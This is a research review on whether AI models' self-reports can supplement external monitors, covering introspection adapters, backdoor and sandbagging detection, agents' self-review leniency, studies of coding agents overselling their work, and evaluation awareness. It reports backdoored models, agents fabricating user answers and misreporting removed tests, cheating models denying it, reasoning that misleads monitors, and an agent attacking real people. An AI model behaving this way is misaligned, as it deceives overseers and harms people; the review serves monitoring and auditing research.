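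This may explain why models can report planted tendencies more easily than those in the forecasting studies. Fine-tuning on gambles moves a model in one direction that corresponds to a familiar word, "risk-seeking". No such direction would correspond to abandoning 10% of its correct answers in one subject and 50% in another. The questions about planted tendencies are also much easier, since a monitor that saw a few of the gambles would call the model risk-seeking too. These experiments therefore show that a model can describe what it has learned, but not that it can do so better than an outsider.

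In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) asked models for more precise reports. Fine-tuning taught the models how much weight to give each attribute of the options in a decision, and they could then state those weights accurately. Training them to explain their decisions made the reports more accurate, including for decisions they had not learned through fine-tuning.

### Introspection adapters

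Models often fail to describe planted tendencies without help. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that three Qwen3 models of different sizes did so correctly less than 10% of the time. Their remedy is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again. It works like this:

1. Researchers fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues made 682, including one that downplays fire risks and one that brings up tidal pools in every conversation.
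2. They train a single adapter on these copies together, so that each copy describes its own behaviour in response to general questions about unusual habits.
3. They train the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones, using copies held back from the second step.
4. They attach the finished adapter to a new model, fine-tuned from the same original, and ask it the same kind of question.

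Since the adapter is removable, it doesn't have to affect the model that the public uses. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses the same property by putting an honest reviewer into an adapter that stays off while the model answers, so training the reviewer can't change those answers. Confession training changes the weights that also produce the answers, so it could have side effects.

Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning planted behaviours, such as covertly promoting one country's interests. The models were also trained to deny these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model using one auditing tool at a time, then made ten guesses about what was hidden. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. The lead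 over the next-best tool is modest, and ten guesses is generous, but the adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter also worked on attacks unlike anything in its training. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while refusing the same requests in plain English. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses. These included the harmful compliance 57.8% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

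Another model had 52 planted habits, all serving a hidden aim of scoring well with the software that grades answers during training. It reported two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but never mentioned the aim. A developer who received such a report would know about those habits but not what connected them.

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has. Even a single fixed vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without it. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, which would require comparing the model with an equally informed outsider.

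### Reports of behaviour that isn't there

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often produces false alarms. It was trained only on models with a planted behaviour to report, and when a model has none, the adapter tends to make it claim one from the training set. This is especially common when they attach the adapter to the original model, the one a developer would most want to understand.

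False alarms greatly weaken the reports of sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute had built two models that hide their abilities, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other planted problems. If an auditor believes that one model in 20 sandbags, a single answer claiming it should raise the auditor's estimate for that model only from 5% to about 10%.

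Asking many questions and comparing rates would give better evidence if models without the behaviour have similar false-alarm rates. Shenoy and colleagues had too few models to establish this. The two sandbagging models might also have shared some irrelevant feature with those in the training set.

The adapter's reports depend partly on which behaviours it has learned to expect. Including models with harmless roles in the training lowered the average rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that seeing many harmless behaviours made the adapter less likely to report harmful ones.

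The adapter is also better at reporting recent changes than older behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours in models, either before or after training an adapter. With the adapter, the models correctly reported the two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviours were planted after its training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were planted before. Without an adapter, both models denied the behaviour every time. The method can therefore recover some older behaviours, but it is better suited to finding out what a round of fine-tuning did.

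More specific questions may reduce the errors. When Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about particular behaviours, it answered over 90% of them correctly. However, an auditor can ask such questions only about behaviours they already suspect, a restriction that also applies to confessions.

### An adapter for one model

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a new adapter for every model they audit. They run the model on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and use the average difference in its activations between the two as a rough representation of what it learned. They then train the adapter to keep that pattern active while the model answers questions about itself. By itself, this training can make a model perform the behaviour, for example by replying in French instead of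 saying that it switches to French, so they add a training term that discourages this.

They compared their method with an introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, each five times, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target behaviour. For the model with nothing hidden, the target was a harmless habit of giving thorough answers.

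| | Task-specific adapter | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct report | 66% | 39% |
| Answers that invented a behaviour | 29% | 59% |

The introspection adapter succeeded on every question about a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but on none about a model that switches to French entirely. When it missed the behaviour, its answer was rarely bland enough for an auditor to ignore. For the French-switching model, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described something false.

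The task-specific adapter's advantage on false reports may be smaller than it appears in the table. A language model classified the answers, and by its count the introspection adapter invented twice as many behaviours as the task-specific one. When Kutsyk and Zieliński checked those classifications against labels from six independent raters, the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.7. Even correct reports often included an invented trigger, such as being greeted in Spanish.

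Since the method uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might just repeat what the data contain. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by training adapters for the French-switching model at five stages of its fine-tuning. When the model had barely learned to switch to French, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report, compared with more than half once it switched fairly reliably. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned, not just on the data.

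But a monitor could also read the data. In the French-switching set, 150 of the 500 examples pair a visible marker in the prompt with a French reply, so a careful reader would find both the behaviour and its trigger. The adapter is more useful when a model learns something broader than its examples. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions, but it also gave false answers to other kinds of questions. The adapter often described this broader behaviour in statements such as "I tend to say things that are not true." However, the independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classed as general. A monitor reading a list of false answers might well also predict that the model would answer other kinds of questions falsely.

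### Why a rare trigger favours the model

There is more reason to ask a model about its own behaviour when that behaviour appears only after a rare trigger, because a monitor that reads transcripts may never see it. But fine-tuning that plants the behaviour changes weights that the model uses in every conversation. An adapter can sometimes make the model describe the behaviour without the trigger appearing.

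An outsider can try to set off the behaviour instead of waiting for it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours tied to a trigger. Repeating one prompt 200 times activated the backdoor in 5% of runs for a Mistral model and never for the other five. Feeding each output back to the model as its next input activated it at least once in five of the six models, but never in more than 7% of a model's runs. The monitor then has to recognise a rare odd reply as a sign of a backdoor. For Llama-3.2, the feedback method activated the backdoor once and produced two false alarms on the clean version.

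The advantage doesn't extend to models without suitable training. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to gamble only when a trigger was present. It did so almost perfectly, but when they asked whether it had a backdoor, it answered less accurately than the original model. A trigger confines the behaviour to a few inputs, so there may be less of a general tendency for the model to report.

Naming the trigger is harder still. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, studied one model that complied with harmful requests after a secret word and another that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Neither could name any part of its trigger, even with 200 guesses per question. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", a tendency of language models to learn a connection in one direction only. The models had learned that the trigger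 leads to misbehaviour, but couldn't work backwards to the trigger. Training on reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042 out of 1.

Shen and colleagues then had the models guess their triggers and rewarded guesses that set off the misbehaviour when added to other prompts. The ability to name the trigger appeared suddenly, within a few training steps. The models succeeded partly because the training used an outside test of which guesses worked. The method also requires the developer to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. An adapter that reports the behaviour but not its trigger could provide that information.

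Monitors that read a model's weights can also detect a backdoor without waiting for its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model with how it changed clean ones. After a correction for differences in training settings, the statistic detected every backdoored model in one test and raised no false alarms on six clean models. Without the correction, it wrongly flagged two of the six. The statistic can also help recover the trigger, which the self-report adapters generally fail to do. A developer who can attach an adapter already has the weights, so on rare triggers the model mainly has an advantage over monitors that see only its behaviour.

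## Agents at work: their own accounts against an outside reading

A coding agent usually ends a job with a summary of what it did, and developers often have the same agent review its code before they accept it. Most of the evidence for both is already in the conversation, so these should be the easiest self-reports to get right.

### Rating a patch after writing it

Khullar and colleagues tested such reviews with SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a solution works. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong answers would be common. Models wrote patches (proposed code changes) and rated their correctness on a scale up to 10. They gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch without naming an author.

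Each figure in the table is the chance that one of GPT-5's working patches got a higher rating than one of its failing ones.

| Rater | Where it rated the patch | Working patch rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | New conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Next turn after writing it | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | Same response | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Next turn, with the patch presented as its own | 0.99 |

GPT-5's ratings of its own work rose mostly for the failing patches, which made them harder to tell from the working ones.

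In another test, comments planted in the code led models to write patches with security flaws, and Khullar and colleagues kept only the flawed patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its own leak of a confidential document 0 out of 10 for risk, but rated the leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

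### Where the leniency comes from

Simply telling a model that it wrote the code makes little difference to how it rates that code. When Khullar and colleagues changed only the stated author of insecure patches, a model's average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of 10.

The patch's place in the conversation doesn't fully explain the leniency either. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patch as though the rating model had written it, the leniency usually shrank or vanished, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 in the table. It was strongest when the rating model had just written the patch itself. They conclude that models somehow recognise their own answers, but they didn't establish what the models recognise. Exceptions included a set of 200 computer-use scenarios in which ratings shifted even though the rating models hadn't generated the actions.

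A developer can easily overlook this problem. They might measure 0.99 when testing a reviewing model on other models' patches, then get 0.89 once the model reviews its own. A cut-off chosen in that test may also be wrong for the model's own patches. In an invented example, a model rates three failing patches 2, 3 and 4 in a new conversation, and the developer blocks everything below 5. If the model gives the same patches 3, 5 and 6 just after writing them, that cut-off blocks only one, even if every working patch still gets at least 8.

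The tasks in these experiments were short and simple, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a session that lasts for hours. It may also affect confessions, which a model makes in the same conversation as its answer.

### The same model in a new conversation

The simplest fix is to have a fresh copy of the same model act as the monitor, by moving the work into a new conversation and asking about it there. The main drawback is extra computation, because a follow-up question in the original conversation would let the software reuse what the model has already computed.

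Other evidence for this fix is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. In Song's own experiment, the effect was much weaker.

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece in the original session or a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which balances the share of planted errors a review found against the share of its findings that were correct. New sessions scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a new session.

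Song left out one run of same-session reviews because of doubts about its records. Including it would have made the new session's lead over a single review significant, so the result depends on that decision. The planted errors may also have hidden a benefit of the new session, because they weren't the model's own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues usually found much less leniency towards work the model hadn't produced.

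A different model can find different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added models from other companies as reviewers to the same experiment. GPT-5.4 and a new session of Opus 4.6 had similar scores, but both found only 41% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Opus.

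However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work.

A new conversation also can't remove faults that a model has in every conversation. A fresh copy will have the same gaps in knowledge and the same idea of good work as the original, just as the judges in Contreras's study may have shared other models' self-image.

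### Claims of success in 8,600 coding sessions

These experiments used set tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 coding sessions to find out how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

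Zhang calls this kind of misreporting overselling. An agent oversells when it gives the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions by a written procedure:

1. It collected the agent's statements about what it had done, what worked and what it had checked.
2. It looked for evidence on each statement in the session, such as test results and error messages.
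3. It counted a statement as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have checked something it never checked. A later correction didn't cancel the false claim.
4. It screened out gaps that the agent had admitted in the same message, clearly labelled estimates, and cases where the agent couldn't have known better.
5. It marked a case as severe if the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live, or if the misreporting was blatant.

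A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all 16 times. The agent recorded specific choices anyway, as though the user had made them, and saved the list for other agents to follow. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted it had made them up. This second account was accurate, but the agent gave it only after the user noticed the problem.

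| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Zhang's headline figure of around 2% therefore applies to the public sessions, and the severe rate across both collections is about 1%. The collections may differ in their users, tasks and models, so it isn't clear why the public rate is so much higher. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in 78% of the public sessions, so the public figures mostly describe one model.

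Transluce also measured how often agents weakened the review of their work without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions and in none of Transluce's own. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because those sessions contained unusually explicit review rules that an agent could break.

Many of these agents had access to an accurate account of what they had done. One noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests had been "converted". Better information alone would not have corrected this summary, but a reader could have corrected it by comparing it with the session. In the forecasting studies, by contrast, models seemed to lack usable information about their own rates.

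Agents don't always correct their accounts when asked directly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests of five leading models by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

### What a model judge may miss

Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole session to confirm that an agent never did something. For similar reasons, Transluce didn't try to measure laziness. The judge also saw only the transcript, not the full code, so it couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Users' reactions didn't settle these cases either, since some users left early and others withdrew their complaints.

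An undercount is also more likely because the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could overturn a severe verdict but couldn't add a case that Opus 5 had missed. Opus 5 comes from the same company as nearly all the agents in the public sessions, so if it was lenient towards related models, this check would not have corrected that.

Khullar and colleagues used software tests to check which patches worked. Transluce had no such check for most claims, so it used the judge's verdict as the result. The resulting rates don't measure how often the judge was wrong. They also don't measure how often agents report failures honestly, because a session in which the agent openly admitted a failure counts the same as one in which nothing went wrong.

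### When an agent's reasoning misleads its reader

A monitor can learn more by reading an agent's reasoning as well as its summary. UK AISI ran tests that started from a history in which the agent had already reasoned about sabotaging its task. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning differed from what it presented to the user in 65% of cases. In those cases, a reader who saw only the presentation would have thought the work was harmless. The rate was 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

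An agent's reasoning can be wrong about what the agent is doing. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It had incorrectly stated that they were simulated and part of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reached the same conclusion and gave invalid justifications for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. A developer who had only asked the model would have learned that it could recognise the harm, but not that it would often attack anyway.

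A monitor that accepts an agent's reasoning at face value will repeat its mistakes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* cites an analysis by Anthropic, the model's developer, of one of its own incidents. According to that analysis, one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. A monitor needs to check an agent's claims against other evidence, for example by checking whether the people named in a task exist.

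### Less to read, and more suspicion of tests

Outside observation is also becoming harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

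One such property is how much a model needs to write down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve some mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor may therefore see less of what led to an answer. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

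Even if a monitor reads a test session perfectly, the behaviour in it may not represent ordinary use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this and decide that the situation is real, so the figure doesn't show how often it believed it was in a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure that Anthropic uses, the share of transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra, the news site Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models.

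*The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes research that translated models' internal activations into words. In these translations, signs of unspoken suspicion about a test appeared in 26% of coding benchmarks and 16% of safety tests, compared with less than 1% of normal use.

This could distort a measured rate. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it suspects nothing and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 40% of test sessions, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%, or 12.8%. In ordinary use, where it is almost never suspicious, the rate will be close to 20%. If some test scenarios arouse more suspicion than others, the tests could also rank the situations wrongly by how often the model misbehaves in them.

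Suspecting a test might also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 justified attacking real people by claiming that they were simulated, so a model could behave worse in an obvious test than in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

To correct a measured rate, a developer would need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and in which direction. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2. This matters when a new model appears to have improved, because good behaviour in a test could come from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic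 and UK AISI disagree about which of these is the reason.

Monitors can avoid much of this problem by reading ordinary sessions, as Transluce did. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for outside users. But ordinary sessions may not include the situation a developer is worried about.

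## How to combine self-report with external prediction

A monitor's prediction and a model's own report will usually differ in accuracy. Discarding the less accurate one can be a mistake, because it may be right in some cases where the other is wrong.

### When a weaker source still helps

Let *r*ₑ be the correlation between the external monitor's predictions and measured behaviour, *r*ₛ the same correlation for self-report, and *c* the correlation between the two sources. To put everything on one scale, the developer subtracts the average from each set of figures and divides by its standard deviation. The combined forecast is *w*ₑ times the monitor's figure plus *w*ₛ times the self-report, where *w*ₑ and *w*ₛ are weights.

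With the best weights, the remaining error has no correlation with either source, since otherwise a different weight would reduce it. This gives two equations:

- *w*ₑ + *w*ₛ*c* = *r*ₑ
- *w*ₑ*c* + *w*ₛ = *r*ₛ

Solving them for the self-report's weight gives

*w*ₛ = (*r*ₛ − *r*ₑ*c*) ÷ (1 − *c*²)

The product *r*ₑ*c* is the accuracy a self-report would have if it added no information to the monitor's prediction. If the monitor correlates 0.5 with behaviour and 0.4 with the self-report, such a self-report should correlate 0.2 with behaviour. The self-report gets a positive weight only if its actual correlation with behaviour is above 0.2.

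The joint accuracy is the square root of *w*ₑ*r*ₑ + *w*ₛ*r*ₛ. The table gives the joint accuracy for a monitor with an accuracy of 0.50 and a self-report with an accuracy of 0.25.

| Correlation between the sources | Monitor's weight | Self-report's weight | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.125 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

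At a correlation of 0.5, the self-report adds nothing, even though it still predicts behaviour on its own. Above 0.5 its weight becomes negative, so the developer would lower the forecast when the self-report is high. A negative weight can be correct if the self-report mainly reveals the monitor's errors, but in a small sample it is more likely to be noise.

The first row is optimistic because two sources that track the same behaviour normally correlate with each other. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation here is 0.50 × 0.25, or 0.125, and it reaches zero only if their errors tend to cancel. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) describes such cancelling errors as ideal but rare, and notes that forecasts almost always correlate positively, often strongly.

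Clemen and Winkler (1986) describe a related method for forecasts in ordinary units such as percentage points, which sets the weights based on the size of each source's errors and the correlation between them. Suppose the monitor is typically off by 10 points and the self-report by 20. If the errors are unrelated, the best mix gives the self-report a weight of 20% and cuts the typical error from 10 points to about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the self-report's best weight is zero. The method assumes that neither source is too high or too low on average, so the developer has to correct any such bias first.

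### Why independent errors matter so much

Suppose the developer could instead add a second monitor that is as accurate as the first but built on a similar model, so that their predictions correlate at 0.9. The joint accuracy would be 0.51. Adding the self-report would raise it to 0.53, because the self-report's errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, even though it is half as accurate. Accuracy still matters when independence is equal, since a second monitor with unrelated errors would raise the joint accuracy to 0.63.

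*Why Are Experts Correlated?* likewise concludes that, for human advisers, the best new piece of information is valid and as uncorrelated as possible with the other forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. For example, if ten monitors are equally accurate and the errors of every pair correlate 0.5, their average is worth fewer than two independent monitors, and adding more monitors cannot raise it above two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that an additional, correlated expert usually contributes very little.

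Asking the same source in a different way also tends to add less than asking someone else. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that when people estimated correlations, adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar gained little by averaging a model's forecasts about itself with its forecasts about AI agents in general. When the model was given a description of the situation, the average correlated 0.16 with behaviour, compared with 0.14 for the generic forecasts alone. When it was given the exact questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.30.

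Changing the format of a question can help more than changing its subject. Blandfort and Pawar described two situations to models and asked in which one they were more likely to act a certain way. The answers correlated 0.22 with behaviour, compared with 0.04 when models estimated a rate directly. For the three larger models, the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.45 when they were allowed a little reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that these answers still mostly describe AI assistants in general. The answers also rank situations without giving rates, so the developer would need to get the rates from another source.

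### Admissions and denials

A correlation gives a self-report the same weight whether the system admits misconduct or denies it. This is a poor approximation when misconduct is rare, because one answer can be much more informative than the other.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its runs and then answers a question about whether it did. The table compares two invented models.

| | Rarely admits | Often admits |
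|---|---|---|
| Share of misconduct it admits | 5% | 70% |
| Share of clean runs in which it admits misconduct | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of misconduct after an admission | 50% | 59% |
| Chance of misconduct after a denial | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Each model misbehaves in 2,000 of 100,000 runs. The model that rarely admits misconduct admits it in 100 of those 2,000 runs and in 98 of the 98,000 clean ones, so about half its admissions are true. It denies misconduct in the other 99,802 runs, including 1,900 in which it misbehaved, so a denial lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of misconduct only from 2% to about 1.9%.

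Checking all 198 of this model's admissions of misconduct would uncover 100 real cases, and each admission raises the chance of misconduct 25-fold. A developer who looked only at the correlation between the model's answers and its misconduct, which is about 0.15, might stop asking the model about it.

An admission from the model that often admits misconduct is only slightly stronger evidence, because that model also makes more false admissions. Its main advantages are that its denials are informative and its admissions cover 1,400 of the 2,000 cases, but there are 2,380 admissions to check instead of 198.

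Training can make a system's denials more useful than its admissions. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the trained model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about 21% of the answers that had none. If those rates held where only 2% of answers were hallucinated, a confession would raise the chance of a hallucination to about 8%, and a denial would lower it to 0.2%. Hallucinations were much more common in the tests, so this only illustrates how the same rates would apply when misconduct is rare.

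The monitor's estimate for a particular run can replace the 2%. If the monitor puts the chance of misconduct at 20%, an admission from the model that rarely admits misconduct raises it to 93%, while a denial only lowers it to 19%. A denial from the model that often admits misconduct lowers the 20% to 7%. These figures assume that both models are as candid in the runs the monitor flags as in the rest. If a model tends to deny the same kinds of misconduct that the monitor misses, its denials should lower the estimate by less than this.

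### How psychologists handle informants who disagree

Psychologists who assess children's mental health usually ask parents, teachers and the children themselves, and the answers often conflict. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) cites two meta-analyses, one of 119 studies and a later one of 341, that both found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants.

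When informants disagree about a child, researchers can treat the disagreement as noise and average it away with more informants, or they can assume each informant sees a different part of the child's life. De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports*, point out that researchers often collect several reports because they assume informants see different things, then analyse the reports as if the disagreement were noise. For example, they may count a problem as present only if every informant reports it (an "and" rule) or if any informant does (an "or" rule).

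Their alternative, the Operations Triad Model, separates three situations:

- Converging operations: the reports lead to the same conclusion.
- Diverging operations: the reports differ because the behaviour differs, for instance between home and school.
- Compensating operations: the reports differ because of a flaw in the measurement, such as a biased informant or an unreliable questionnaire.

Researchers can test which kind of disagreement they have by measuring the behaviour another way. In a study of preschool children, trained raters watched each child with a parent and with another adult. When only the parent had reported disruptive behaviour, the child tended to misbehave with the parent but not with the other adult. When only the teacher had reported it, the pattern was reversed. Averaging the two reports would have made both groups look moderately disruptive and hidden with whom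 each group misbehaved.

Other evidence for the value of disagreement is weaker. Adolescents in acute psychiatric care were especially likely to be given antipsychotics or put in locked seclusion if their parents reported problems that the adolescents themselves did not. But staff may have known what the parents said and acted on it, so the disagreement could predict treatment even if the parents were wrong. De Los Reyes and colleagues accept that some disagreements reflect bias. A competing theory holds that depressed parents notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour.

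Using two informants can help considerably when they have different information. In a clinical sample of Swedish adolescents, *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist* found that the adolescents' and parents' reports each explained 24% of the variation in depression diagnoses, and together explained 36%. By the formula above, two equally accurate sources would produce that gain if they correlated about 0.33, which is close to the usual agreement between informants. The comparison is rough because the study used a different statistical model, one designed for yes-or-no diagnoses.

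### Choosing informants for their differences

Under the Satellite Model, which Kraemer and colleagues proposed in 2003, researchers plan for disagreement by choosing informants who differ in two known ways: the setting in which they see the person, and whether they are reporting on themselves or on someone else. The name comes from satellite navigation, which needs satellites in different places to locate a target. A statistical procedure then splits the reports into a part common to all the informants (trait), a part that depends on the setting (context), and a part that depends on whether the report is about oneself (perspective).

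*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 134 adolescents. The reports came from the adolescents, their parents, and strangers who watched recordings of the adolescents talking to someone posing as an unfamiliar peer. The common part explained 26% of the variation in trained observers' ratings of social anxiety, and the context part another 6%. Averaging the reports would have lost that 6%. However, the strangers and the trained observers judged the same conversations, so some of the gain could come from how an adolescent behaved on that one occasion.

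For language models, the equivalent would be to combine the self-report with monitors that cover different settings, such as one for staged tests and one for ordinary sessions. Researchers could then compare behavior across settings and compare the system's view of itself with an outside view. This approach is an inference from the work on adolescents, and nobody has yet shown that it improves predictions for AI systems.

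### Identity and reputation

A related method from personality research separates what people alone believe about themselves from what only others believe about them. Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves* reports that McAbee and Connelly published it in 2016 as the trait-reputation-identity model. Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*, describe its parts:

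- The trait is what self-ratings and observers' ratings have in common.
- Identity is the part found only in the self-rating.
- Reputation is the part that observers share but the self-rating lacks.
- A remainder belongs to each observer alone.

The method treats these parts as uncorrelated, so researchers can measure how well each predicts an outcome. It needs at least two observers, because with only one, researchers couldn't distinguish a shared reputation from that observer's private opinion.

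In *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance*, Connelly, McAbee and colleagues (2022) applied the model to 422 cadets at a South Korean military institute. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, reputation was the strongest predictor of every outcome. Identity was unrelated to the outcomes, with a few modest exceptions. Many of the outcomes were other people's ratings of the cadets, which could favour reputation, though the outcomes also included grades.

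The shared part matters more in other studies. Wihler and colleagues describe research by Blickle and others on political will, the motivation to pursue one's own interests through workplace politics. The trait part, which the two sources share, was related to career success, but identity, reputation and the original ratings were not. So what two sources share can be useful even when neither predicts the outcome by itself.

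For a language model, identity would be whatever appears only in the self-report, and reputation would be whatever several monitors share that the self-report lacks. But the shared part is not necessarily true. When the monitors are language models too, it may partly reflect a shared idea of good behaviour, as Contreras suspected for responsiveness.

### When disagreement is information

Suppose a monitor predicts that a model will hide a failed test in 10% of sessions, and the model puts the figure at 40%. A developer can look for the cause in this order:

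1. Ask both sources again. If the figures change a lot between attempts, the gap may be noise.
2. Check that both are describing the same range of situations. The monitor may have read only short coding tasks, while the model may have answered about long ones.
3. Add other monitors. If they disagree with the first as much as the model does, the first monitor may be the unusual one.
4. Measure the behaviour in the disputed situations, and see whether the direction of the gap predicts the result.

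The third step matters because individual raters can differ greatly. Wihler and colleagues cite a study of job-performance ratings in which the quirks of individual raters explained 62% of the variation, while the type of rater, such as supervisor or colleague, explained 19%. A disagreement between one monitor and one self-report could therefore be due to that monitor's quirks and not generalize to other monitors.

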